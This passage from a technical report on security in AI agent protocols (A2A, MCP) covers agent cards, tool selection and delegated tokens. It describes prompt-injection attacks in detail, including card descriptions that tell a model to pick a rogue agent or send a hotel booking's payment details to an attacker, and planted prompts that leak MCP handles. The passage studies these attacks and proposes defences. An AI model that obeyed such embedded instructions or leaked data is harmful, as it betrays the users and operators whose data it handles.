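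There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software vendor API7, argues that only the server knows which skills, data and actions a caller may use. A strict rule of one owner per conversation would also stop three colleagues from sharing a conversation to plan a trip. Implementers can also fill the gap themselves. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lets its agent broker remember conversations by context identifier only if the operator has set up a login policy that reliably identifies each user.

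Agent A can't tell whether Agent B fills the gap in the specification, because opaque execution hides B's internal checks and the agent card has no field for them. Developers can also easily fill it incorrectly. While answering the report, ishymko fixed "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code. The main practical objection to the rule that Lotfi and colleagues propose seems weak, because a conversation's owner could still let coworkers join it.

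Careful readers disagree about what section 13.1 of the current specification requires. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, says it requires an authorisation check on every operation. Lotfi and colleagues read it as covering only operations on tasks. On AGNTCY's reading, B would have to check something when a stranger enters conversation X, but would still decide for itself who belongs there. An explicit sentence about contexts in the specification would settle the disagreement.

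A2ABreak therefore uses "flaw" in a narrow sense. An agent that ties each conversation to its owner complies with A2A, but so does an agent that lets anyone into its conversations. The firm can't tell from compliance alone how the travel agency handles each of the 11 flaws, so it has to ask. The agency can protect its conversations on its own, but it can't carry the employee's identity down the chain unless the other agents cooperate. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a property that depends on this cooperation has to be part of the protocol.

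An explicit rule doesn't guarantee correct software either. A2A restricts access to tasks, but *Reference Grafting in A2A* (Sakazi, Bruskin and Gelman), a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, described a server that applied the restriction on only one route. The server refused when an attacker requested a victim's task directly. When the attacker sent a new message that referred to the task, the server loaded it and returned the contents.

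The A2ABreak team told A2A's maintainers about the two flaws it considers most severe, context injection and lost identity. The project's technical steering committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

### Twelve risks in four protocols

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues took a broader and coarser approach, comparing MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP on twelve weaknesses, four for each phase in the life of an agent or tool.

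| Phase | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Creation | Weak identity checks; registration files that anyone can alter; names that can collide; no basic security policy for newcomers |
| Operation | No firm link between a component and its provider; too little control over shared data; excessive or long-lived privileges; no limits on the rate of requests |
| Update | Old credentials that stay valid; no protection against a return to vulnerable versions; unverified updates; dependencies that change unnoticed |

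The assessment rated the likelihood and the impact of every weakness in each protocol from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk. MCP and Agora had the worst results, with high overall risk in both operation and updates. A2A ranked in the middle, mainly because OAuth tokens limit how far an intruder can get. ANP did best on identity, which it secures cryptographically, but no protocol had a low risk throughout.

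These ratings are judgements about the protocols' designs, made without incident data because the protocols had so few public deployments. At least one rating doesn't fit the current A2A, since it assumes that agent cards carry no cryptographic signature, whereas version 1.0 allows one. The ratings also differ from A2ABreak in what they assess. They treat a protocol as riskier when a safeguard is optional, while Lotfi and colleagues assume that everybody uses it.

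Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of the twelve weaknesses experimentally. They connected an MCP client to two servers, a legitimate payment provider and an attacker, which both offered a payment tool with the same name. The client had to authorise a payment through the legitimate provider, 100 times under each condition. When the client took the first tool with the right name, the attacker's tool ran every time if it was listed first and never if it was listed second. When the client compared the tools' descriptions with the task, the attacker's tool again ran either every time or never, depending on which server had the more reassuring description. When the attacker copied the legitimate description and the client broke ties at random, the attacker's tool ran 52 times out of 100.

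The experiment proves that a client can follow MCP and still pay through the wrong provider, because the protocol doesn't bind a tool's name to the server that provides it. A client that always recorded the server along with the name would avoid this mistake. The experiment doesn't estimate how often real assistants make it, because the zeros and hundreds follow from the selection rules and 52 is roughly what a coin flip would give.

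### From sessions to handles in MCP

MCP's July 2026 revision changed which party has to keep track of ongoing work. In the previous version, from November 2025, a client opened a session, and the server issued an identifier that the client attached to every later request. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), handles replace sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls creates a handle, such as a shopping basket identifier, and the language model passes it back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. This helps operators a lot because any copy of a server can now answer any request.

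The session identifier travelled in a header that the model did not see, whereas a handle appears in the conversation, alongside any text that strangers have contributed. The project's maintainers consider this visibility an advantage because the model can combine handles from several tools. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an instruction hidden in a support ticket could get the model to reveal a handle. A server that requires only the handle would then let the attacker continue the victim's work. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, concludes that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the people who deploy it.

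That is partly right. The old protocol also left developers to decide whether to tie a session to a user's identity, and a leaked handle is harmless if the server checks on every request that the caller owns the basket. But developers who had built that check around the session now have to rebuild it, and the string they are protecting has become easier to steal.

The revision also made some rules stricter. Servers may now ask the user a question only while handling a request from that user's client, a limit that earlier versions only recommended. In the final version, as announced by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must check which login server sent a response if the response names one, and they may not reuse one login server's credentials with another.

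### A requirement that went missing

The loss of sessions caused more trouble for long jobs. MCP's Tasks extension lets a server answer a request with a task identifier, which the client later uses to collect the result. The maintainers removed the command that listed a client's tasks because without sessions a server could not safely determine which tasks to show.

They had also accepted a rule that servers MUST check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. That rule never reached the published text, as Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) documents. The accepted proposal has four security points, and the extension's specification repeats three of them word for word. One of these requires task identifiers to be hard to guess and allows servers to use them as credentials. Under the published rules, a server may let anyone who obtains an identifier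 read the task's result, answer its questions or cancel it. A2A at least requires servers to restrict access to tasks.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, traced the omission through the project's records. The person who added the rule to the proposal also wrote the three-point version of the specification, in the same set of changes. The team behind the compliance tests knew about the rule but excluded it because a tester can't see from outside whether a server checks permissions. The tests exclude the requirement for hard-to-guess identifiers for a similar reason, but that requirement is still in the specification. Mindgard concludes that somebody dropped the sentence by accident, and has told the maintainers.

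MCP's core rules can be read as already requiring servers to keep data from unauthorised parties. Mindgard argues that the passage is about accepting only tokens issued for that server, and that a server could follow it and still give one user's results to another. The wording is broad enough to support either reading, much like section 13.1 of A2A. But the extension's drafters evidently thought the general rule was not enough, since they wrote a specific one. The extension's specification is still marked as a draft, so it would be easy to correct, although the July announcement promoted the extension and developers are already building on it.

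### The NSA's advice to deployers

In May 2026, before the revision, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which describes the protocol's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Authorisation was optional, and the specification had no binding rules on how to renew or revoke access tokens. It gave basic advice on logging but left the details to implementers, many of whom recorded little or nothing. The guidance adds that many deployments had no authentication.

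The NSA is also concerned that a harmless server, once approved by a user, can later gain new abilities or access to more data, often without another request for consent. It quotes a statement in MCP's own documentation that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The July announcement lists no change that would require a new approval.

The NSA makes nine recommendations. An organisation can follow eight of them without help from anyone else:

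- choose MCP software that somebody still maintains;
- separate tools according to how sensitive their data is;
- check the parameters of every call;
- run tools in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach;
- treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on;
- log every call with its parameters and the identities involved;
- keep an inventory of MCP software and patch it;
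- scan the network for servers that nobody authorised.

The remaining recommendation is to sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or resend them later. MCP has no standard way to do this, and signing works only if the receiver checks the signature, as with DNSSEC and RPKI. The other eight recommendations resemble the port randomization that DNS resolvers adopted in 2008, which made answers harder to forge but gave resolvers no way to verify them.

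Parts of the guidance need updating. Its warnings about stolen session identifiers now apply to handles instead. MCP's built-in logging feature is being phased out, and the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring data. They have also standardized the names of the fields that link records from different systems, which should make it easier to follow a request from one server to the next. Deployers still decide whether to keep those records.

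## Finding an agent and checking its claims

Before Agent A gives the travel agency any work, it needs Agent B's card and some reason to believe what is on it. A2A has detailed rules for checking whether someone has altered a card, but almost none for checking whether the card was true to begin with.

### Getting the card and checking the server

A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends the fixed web path for public agents, registries for companies and marketplaces, and direct configuration for partners who already know each other. These methods differ mainly in who chooses the agent. If someone at the firm enters the agency's domain in A's settings, a person has already made the most important decision. If A searches a registry for agents that book flights, it relies on whatever admission rules the operator applies. Under a draft standard described in specification.website's *Agentic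 Resource Discovery (ARD)*, each domain would publish a catalogue of its agents and MCP servers, which registries could collect. That would fill registries faster, but the entries would still come from domains seeking business.

When A fetches the card from the agency's domain, it can use the web's certificate system to confirm that it has reached that domain. In a web certificate, a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain. The authority first makes the applicant prove control of the domain, for example by placing a particular file on the site. When A connects, the server proves that it holds the matching private key, and A's software checks that the authority is on its list of trusted ones. The A2A Protocol specification requires encryption in production (MUST) but only recommends checking the certificate (SHOULD). Most web software checks certificates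 anyway, unless a developer turns that off.

A certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain. Someone who registers the agency's name with one letter changed can get a valid certificate for that domain within minutes, usually for free. The certificate also protects the connection rather than the card, so if A gets B's card from a registry, A checks the registry's certificate. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, gives this as a reason to sign cards, since a signature stays with the card and remains valid after someone has stored the card or passed it on.

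### How a card is signed

A digital signature covers an exact string of characters, but the same card can be written in many ways. For example, `{"name": "Agent B", "version": "2.1"}` and `{"version":"2.1","name":"Agent B"}` have the same content in a different order and with different spacing. The signer and the client therefore have to convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. The agency signs B's card as follows:

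1. It leaves out the signatures field, since a signature can't cover itself, and most fields that hold only default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes numbers and text in a fixed style.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can find the public key.
4. It encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a dot and signs the result with its private key. This format is called a JSON Web Signature.
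5. It adds the header and the signature to the card.

Agent A repeats the first two steps on the card it received, gets the agency's public key and uses it to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of B's address since the agency signed the card, the check fails.

A successful signature check proves that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this content. The specification says signatures also let clients verify that a card comes from the claimed provider, but that is true only if the client knows which key belongs to the provider. The specification also does not require a date in the signed header, so an old card that lists an address running outdated software can pass the check for as long as its key remains valid.

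Signing a card is optional (MAY), and checking at least one signature before trusting a card is recommended (SHOULD). Ghumare would make this check a developer's top security priority for the quarter, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you". An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card, change only the address and wait for clients to send their work there.

### Whose key it is

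An attacker who alters the card can also sign it. The attacker creates a new key pair, signs with the private key and puts the address of the public key in the header. A client that fetches the key from that address will find that the signature is valid.

Lotfi and colleagues list this key-trust gap among the 11 flaws they identify. The specification lets clients keep their own store of trusted keys but doesn't require it, and it doesn't require the key to come from the provider's domain. For signatures that vouch for skills, Lotfi and colleagues propose that clients accept only keys from sources set up in advance, never from an address on the card. The same rule would make sense for the card's own signature.

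A looser rule, which would also work between strangers, is to accept a key only if it is hosted on the same domain as the agent. The signature then proves roughly what a web certificate proves and, unlike a certificate, can still be checked on a copy of the card. But an intruder who takes over the agency's web server could replace both the card and the key. A firm that got the agency's public key when it signed the contract would notice the change.

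Once A has the right key, it still has to decide whether it wants to hire this organisation. Ghumare treats this decision as a separate step.

### Skills that nobody has checked

A skill on an agent card consists of an identifier, a name, a description and tags, all written by the agent's owner. A2A has no way to verify any of it. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, a malicious agent publishes a correctly signed card that claims expertise in a sensitive field. A client picks the agent, logs in and sends confidential data. The agent keeps a copy, returns invented results and marks the task as completed, and no error appears because it has followed every rule of the protocol.

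In the conference trip example, a fake agency could collect the employee's passport details and return an itinerary for flights it never booked. If it also hired Agent C, the hotel would reserve a room for the dates on the fake itinerary, and the employee might not discover that there were no flight bookings until they got to the airport.

An accurate card can also mislead, because A2A doesn't define what any skill means. Two agencies can both list "flight booking" when only one can change a ticket afterwards. As Ghumare notes, matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a language model's judgement or a routing table the developer writes by hand.

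### Card text that steers the client

When a language model makes the choice, the wording of the card can decide who gets the job. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests for plane tickets and a set of agent cards that included two for air ticketing. The cards contained no hidden instructions. The researchers changed only the name or the description of an agent:

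| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeated the same text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | Positive description | about 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

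It is reasonable to avoid an agent with a negative description, so the third result isn't worrying. The second matters more, because repeating a description adds no information. Both models are now old, and padding may have less effect on newer ones, but a travel agency has a clear reason to test its card on the models its customers use.

Other cards contain instructions for the model. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up four dummy agents on one machine: one to repeat text, one for weather, one for currency conversion and a rogue. The rogue's description claimed that it did everything well and included an instruction always to choose it. The consultant then asked for the value of a pound in dollars. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the currency agent was made for this question, but it picked the rogue because of the claimed priority. LevelBlue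 reports only this one question and doesn't name the model, so the test doesn't show how often the trick works.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* shows that a card can also change what the client does with its own tools. In the simulation, the client received a hotel booking with the guest's name, dates and payment card details. It put the booking into its model's prompt along with the full text of every stored agent card and a list of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. The hotel agent's description contained a hidden instruction, which led the model to send the whole booking to the attacker's address. The model then delegated the job to the hotel agent as usual, so a guest would have seen an ordinary booking. Keysight sells a product that tests for this attack and gives no success rate, but the demonstration shows that the attack can work even when the client makes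 few mistakes.

Such cards are rare on the open web so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 valid cards and had two people label them independently. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, and its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". The labels cover only the cards' contents, so an agent with a benign card could still be dishonest.

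### Reading a card as data

A card is harmless when ordinary program code reads it as data. The code takes the address from one field and the login method from another, and perhaps compares the tags with a list. An instruction in the description does nothing, because nothing in the program would carry it out. But if a developer pastes the description into a prompt, a model may treat it as an instruction.

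Keysight's attack worked only if the model had access to the card text, the payment details and an unrestricted sending tool at the same time. Agent A could avoid this by choosing the agency in a separate step, using a model with no tools and no details of the request beyond the need for flights and a room in Lisbon. A malicious card could still get its agency chosen unfairly, but it couldn't expose the employee's payment details at that stage.

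*Cartograph* (2026), a design for finding tools, ranks them using only descriptions that the operator's language model writes and the operator signs. A publisher therefore can't improve a tool's ranking by writing better copy. The model presumably still relies on information from the publisher, which an attacker could tamper with, but it can write the descriptions long before any user's data is involved.

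A client can also screen cards before its main model reads them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening system that combines fixed rules with a separate language model, which has no tools or memory for an attacker to exploit. They tested nine models in that role. On 600 real cards with attacks added, the best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered originals. On 260 artificial attack cards, the nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. Most of them caught promotional wording less often than direct commands. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, caught 97% of the artificial cards with embedded instructions but only 57% of those written to influence the ranking.

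False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use. On the 310 cards from the open web, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, and 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 and 129 benign ones. About 9% of these cards were bad. If only 1% were, GPT-5.5 would catch about 9 of the 10 bad cards in every 1,000 but flag about 50 benign ones, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. The study measured only detection, so nobody knows how many of the missed cards would have fooled a working client.

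### Who can shut out a bad agent

No check on a card can show that an agent is honest, so clients have to rely on someone's judgement. The main arrangements differ in who makes it.

| Arrangement | Who can exclude a bad agent | How far the exclusion reaches | What it costs a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company allowlist | The company | That company only | Persuading each customer separately |
| Curated registry | The registry's operator | Every client that relies on that registry | One application, on the operator's terms |
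| Attested skills | The attester, by withdrawing or not renewing its approval | Every client that requires its approval | Testing fees, perhaps for several attesters |
| Decentralised identifiers | Each client for itself | That client only | Almost nothing to join, but no reputation |

An allowlist suits the employee's firm, which probably needs only a few travel agencies and already has contracts with them. It becomes a burden for a firm that needs hundreds of specialised agents. A registry spreads the work of vetting among many clients, but its operator could charge high fees or favour its own agents, and an intruder in the registry could mislead everyone who uses it.

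Lotfi and colleagues favour attestation, in which a third party signs a time-limited statement that an agent has a certain skill. Clients would have to check the statement before handing over a sensitive task. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed agent protocol, ties each credential to one agent's identifier so that another agent can't copy it. It is hard to decide what the attester should test. The sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) contains benchmark results, including a score of 0.75 for using web shops. A learns more from that score than from a phrase like "industry-leading", but still can't tell whether the agent can rebook a missed connection.

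Closer inspection conflicts with opaque execution. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) proposes that testers run each skill in a sandbox before a registry lists it. If the skill is an AI model, they need the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A travel agency that rents its model from an AI company doesn't have the weights, and few AI companies would share them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which deals with skills that an agent installs, makes a more modest proposal with three levels: unverified, examined by a trusted signer, and formally proved to stay within declared limits. It uses fixed levels because an agent might argue for a higher score on a continuous scale. The top level requires access to the skill itself, so a client couldn't apply it to an opaque remote agent. An agency could also pass any test and replace its model the next day. Lotfi and colleagues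 acknowledge that attestation doesn't cover how an agent behaves at run time.

A decentralised identifier, as in ANP, is a name that its owner links to a public document containing the owner's public keys. An agent proves that it owns the name by using the matching private key. ANP's identifiers keep the document on a web domain, so they still depend on domain names and web certificates. But an excluded agent can quickly return under a new name, so clients have good reason to distrust all new names, including those of honest newcomers. *OpenA2A AIP* (Fane, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF by an individual, proposes a trust score based on signals that an agent can't report about itself. This may help established agents more than new ones, which have little behaviour to score.

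*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), another individual draft, instead proposes that certificate authorities vouch for agents and withdraw certificates using the web's existing methods. Clients would have a familiar way to exclude an agent, but they would also depend on the authorities.

### What the web learned from DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed some and didn't tell the public. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 Internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from the Chrome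 browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google used, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any domain, so Google's users were only as safe as the weakest authority on the list. Google also couldn't find out which certificates other authorities had issued in its name. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after the attack, fixes the second problem. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which domain owners can search for certificates they didn't request. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates without proof of logging.

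People can check the logs without blindly trusting their operators. An operator computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint represents the whole log. To prove that a certificate is in a log of *n*, the operator supplies only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion certificates. Anyone who saved an earlier overall fingerprint can also check that the operator has only added entries since then.

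In 2015 Google searched the public logs and found a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it. After further problems, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. But logs help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address Cloudflare uses for its public DNS service. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025.

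### Would a public log of agent cards help?

A log would be most useful for the keys that sign cards. Certificate logs already cover false certificates for the travel agency's domain, but not these keys. The agency knows which keys it created, so it could spot a false one in a log, as Google spotted the false certificate. Fane's draft includes a log of this kind, which records when agents register an identity or receive a credential.

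Logging the cards themselves would also make it harder for a dishonest agent to show inspectors a modest card and customers a different one, provided clients refused unlogged cards. After a failed booking, the firm could look up which skills B advertised on the day A chose it. Some agents show extra skills only to clients who have signed in. For those cards, the log could store just a fingerprint to keep the contents private.

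A log would help much less against false skill claims. Certificate Transparency works because a domain owner can spot a logged certificate it didn't request. If an agent claims a skill it lacks, the only party sure to know is the agent's owner, who has no reason to report it. A log of signing keys still seems worth building, provided the big cloud platforms enforce it as Chrome did for certificates.

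### Agent A looks for a travel agency

Suppose A searches a registry for help with the Lisbon trip and gets four cards. The first is unsigned. A could fetch a fresh copy from the agency's domain and check the server's certificate, but the firm's policy is to skip unsigned cards when there are alternatives.

The second card carries Agent B's name and a valid signature, but the signature uses a different key from the one the firm saved when it signed a contract with the travel agency. The agency may have changed its key, or someone may have copied its card. A doesn't fetch the key from the address in the header. It alerts a person at the firm, who calls the agency on a number from the contract.

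The third belongs to an agency the firm has never heard of. Its certificate is valid, its signing key is on its own domain, and its description is full of praise, but none of this shows that the agency can book a flight. A could ask it for a price without giving the employee's name. If its quotes are good over several trips, someone at the firm might consider a contract. An honest newcomer would lose some business this way, though less than if A ignored it.

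The fourth is the real B's card, signed with the key on file. A's code takes the address from the card and sends B the job. A doesn't need to show B's description to its language model, because the firm wrote its own description when it approved the agency.

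## Passing authority along a chain of agents

Agent B now has the job, but the money it will spend belongs to the employee's firm. When B asks Agent C for a room, C has to decide what B may do on someone else's behalf. Operating system designers faced the same question in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

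The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two sources, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one.

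Agent B can become a confused deputy in much the same way. Suppose the hotel lets the travel agency cancel any room the agency has booked. Another customer asks B to cancel a reservation and gives the employee's reservation number. B logs in to C under its own name, and C cancels the room because the agency has that right.

B should have checked whose reservation it was. Hardy's account suggests why such checks get left out. The compiler's code was correct when it was written, and became unsafe only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. To find the problem, the programmers would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. An agent's operator can add a tool in minutes, and there is no fixed list of places where the agent might use it, because a language model determines that while the agent is running.

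### Why Agent C knows only Agent B

A2A makes confused deputies more likely because agent B logs in to agent C only as itself. Unless someone passes on the employee's identity some other way, C can't tell whether B is booking for the employee, for another customer or for no one.

Having A give B the employee's own access token, which B then forwards to C, is an obvious fix but worse than the original problem. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so B and C could both do everything the token allows.

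Lotfi and colleagues show that A2A's procedure for getting authorisation in the middle of a task can have a similar result. Applied to the trip, their attack works like this, with B as the attacker:

1. C needs a payment guarantee for the room. It changes its task's state to "authorisation required", which B sees.
2. B is working on a task for A, so it puts that task into the same state and passes the request up.
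3. A asks the employee. The request has no field for the original user, the length of the chain or the agent that started it, so it appears to come from A.
4. The employee gets a credential from the firm's payment provider, outside A2A. The provider doesn't know about B or C either, so it can't judge whether the request makes sense.
5. The credential goes down the chain through A and B to C, and B keeps a copy.

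C books the room, and nobody notices anything wrong. B can later use its copy of the credential for things the employee never approved, and can do the same with its other customers' credentials. A2A has a rule about protecting such credentials, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce it across several hops, because the protocol never identifies the agent that is supposed to receive the credential. B could also invent the request, since A cannot check whether C asked for anything.

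The theft depends on the credential passing through B. If the employee could enter the payment details on a page run by the hotel's payment company, B would have nothing to copy. But some software puts credentials in the messages. One of MuleSoft's gateway policies for A2A reads a second access token from the message body, where any agent that relays the message could presumably read it too.

Lotfi and colleagues describe a related flaw, authorisation scope amplification, in which an agent asks for more authority than the original request required. C might need a guarantee for €480, while B passes on a request for €2,000 and permission to change bookings. The employee cannot compare this with C's request because only B's version reaches them. According to AGNTCY, the current draft of the A2A specification leaves the scope, format and lifetime of the resulting credential to the agent's developer,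 the credential's issuer or an extension. The draft forbids agents to assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages in the same task, unless one of those three has provided for it. This rule stops an honest agent from reusing an approval by mistake, but it does not stop a dishonest agent such as B from inflating a request.

### A token that lists the whole chain

Lotfi and colleagues propose that every request for authorisation carry a signed record of who started the job and which agents passed it on. They suggest building this record with an existing IETF standard from 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another at an authorisation server, the server that issues tokens. The trip would need two tokens:

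1. The firm's authorisation server gives A a token for use with B. The employee is the subject, meaning the person for whom the agents act, and A is the actor.
2. A sends B the job along with this token.
3. B takes the token to the same server, proves its own identity and asks for a token it can use at the hotel.
4. The server checks both credentials, decides whether B may act for the employee and issues a second token.
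5. B presents the second token to C.

Without its signature, the second token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://rooms.hotel.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "scope": "room.book",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b.agency.example",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a.firm.example" }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the audience (the service that should accept the token) and the subject. The scope permits only booking a room. The token expires at 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, B, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous actor, A. If C needed to call another agent, a further exchange would make C the outer actor and nest B and A one level deeper.

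Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation and distinguish it from impersonation. If B used an impersonation token, the hotel could not tell B apart from the employee. The server determines which kind of token to issue, but only impersonation is possible if B doesn't submit a credential identifying itself as the actor. A firm that wants a record of the chain therefore has to configure its server to require this credential.

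C can now tell that the booking is for an employee of the firm, if it trusts the firm's server. But when C decides whether to allow the booking, the standard requires it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the list are "informational only". Suppose the hotel has learned that A's software is compromised. It can see A in the token, but under this rule it can't refuse the booking for that reason. It would have to block all the firm's tokens or ask the firm to stop issuing them to A.

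Token exchange therefore restores only part of the lost identity information. The decision takes into account the original user, because the subject is one of the main fields, but not the agents between the user and B. A record of those agents could still help an investigator later. The rule keeps decisions simple, since a service doesn't have to assess agents it has never dealt with.

The list is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it, because the agents don't sign their own entries. The standard requires the server to validate the two credentials it receives, but not to confirm that they belong to the same job. Someone who obtained the employee's token from one job and an agent's credential from another might be able to combine them. The resulting token would have a valid signature but describe a chain that never existed. An optional field called "may_act" can restrict which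 agents may act for the user, but it doesn't identify the job.

A fuller record can also reveal more than the recipient needs. Jones and colleagues recommend including as little data as possible and allow a pseudonym for the user, so the example uses an employee number instead of a name. An agent that only compares room prices does not need the user's name, although the hotel will need it at check-in.

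### Making a stolen token useless

Knowing who is in the chain doesn't stop B from misusing a credential it has copied, so Lotfi and colleagues propose two further restrictions. One is to name the token's audience, as the example does. An airline must refuse a token meant for the hotel, so B can't use it to buy itself a flight.

A token can have more than one audience, but such a token grants more rights than it seems to. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several actions at several services covers every combination. If B asks for permission to book and cancel at both the airline and the hotel, it gets four rights, though the job may need only the rights to book the flight and the room. B should ask for a separate token for each service, with only the actions it needs there.

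The other restriction is proof of possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key. In the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard, an agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent sends the token and a short statement, signed with the private key, that contains the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token. A thief who copies the token can't sign new statements, and a copied statement works only for the same type of request to the same address, for a short time. A service can prevent this reuse too by keeping a record of the unique numbers.

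Agents can get a similar effect with mutual TLS, in which both sides of an encrypted connection present certificates. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends it because ordinary web connections usually authenticate only the server and leave the client to identify itself with a bearer token.

With proof of possession, the payment provider in the trip attack would tie the guarantee to C's key, so B could pass the guarantee along and keep a copy but couldn't use it. The provider would have to know that C is the agent that needs the guarantee and which key belongs to C. A2A's request for authorisation contains neither fact. Proof of possession therefore depends on the record of the chain, or on a private arrangement that provides the same information.

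### Authority that shrinks at every hop

Neither restriction affects what B does with its own valid token. The firm can limit that only by giving B less authority in the first place, and B should give C less still. For the Lisbon trip, the limits might be:

| Agent | Spending limit | Permitted actions | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2,000 | Book or change flights and rooms | One day |
| B | €1,500 | Book flights to Lisbon and a room there | Two hours |
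| C | €480 | Charge for one room for three nights | 15 minutes |

With token exchange, an authorisation server has to narrow the token's scope. A client can request a smaller scope, but the server decides what to grant, and the standard doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. Each hop also requires a call to a server that will serve that agent.

Some credentials can be narrowed by whoever holds them and widened by nobody except the issuer. The best-known design is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014. It relies on a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the firm's payment service uses macaroons:

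1. The service keeps a secret key *K*. It writes a text *t*, which contains an identifier and the €2,000 limit, and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *t*). It gives A both *t* and *s*₀.
2. A writes B's limits as a text *r*₁ and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁). It sends B the two texts and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. B writes C's limits as *r*₂ and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂). It sends C the three texts and *s*₂.
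4. C presents all this when it charges for the room. The service knows *K*, so it can repeat the three calculations and compare the result with *s*₂. It then checks the charge against every limit in the texts.

To remove A's limits, B would need *s*₀, which it can't recover from *s*₁. Adding a looser limit doesn't help either, because the charge has to satisfy every text. The lowest spending limit therefore applies, and C may perform only the actions that all the texts permit. If B wrote "at most €5,000" into *r*₂, C could still spend no more than €1,500.

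The agents can do this without contacting the payment service at each hop, which suits chains that form on the spot. But only someone who knows *K* can check the result, so the design works best where the issuer also checks it, as a payment service does. A plain macaroon is also a bearer credential, so if theft is a concern, it needs an extra restriction that ties it to a key.

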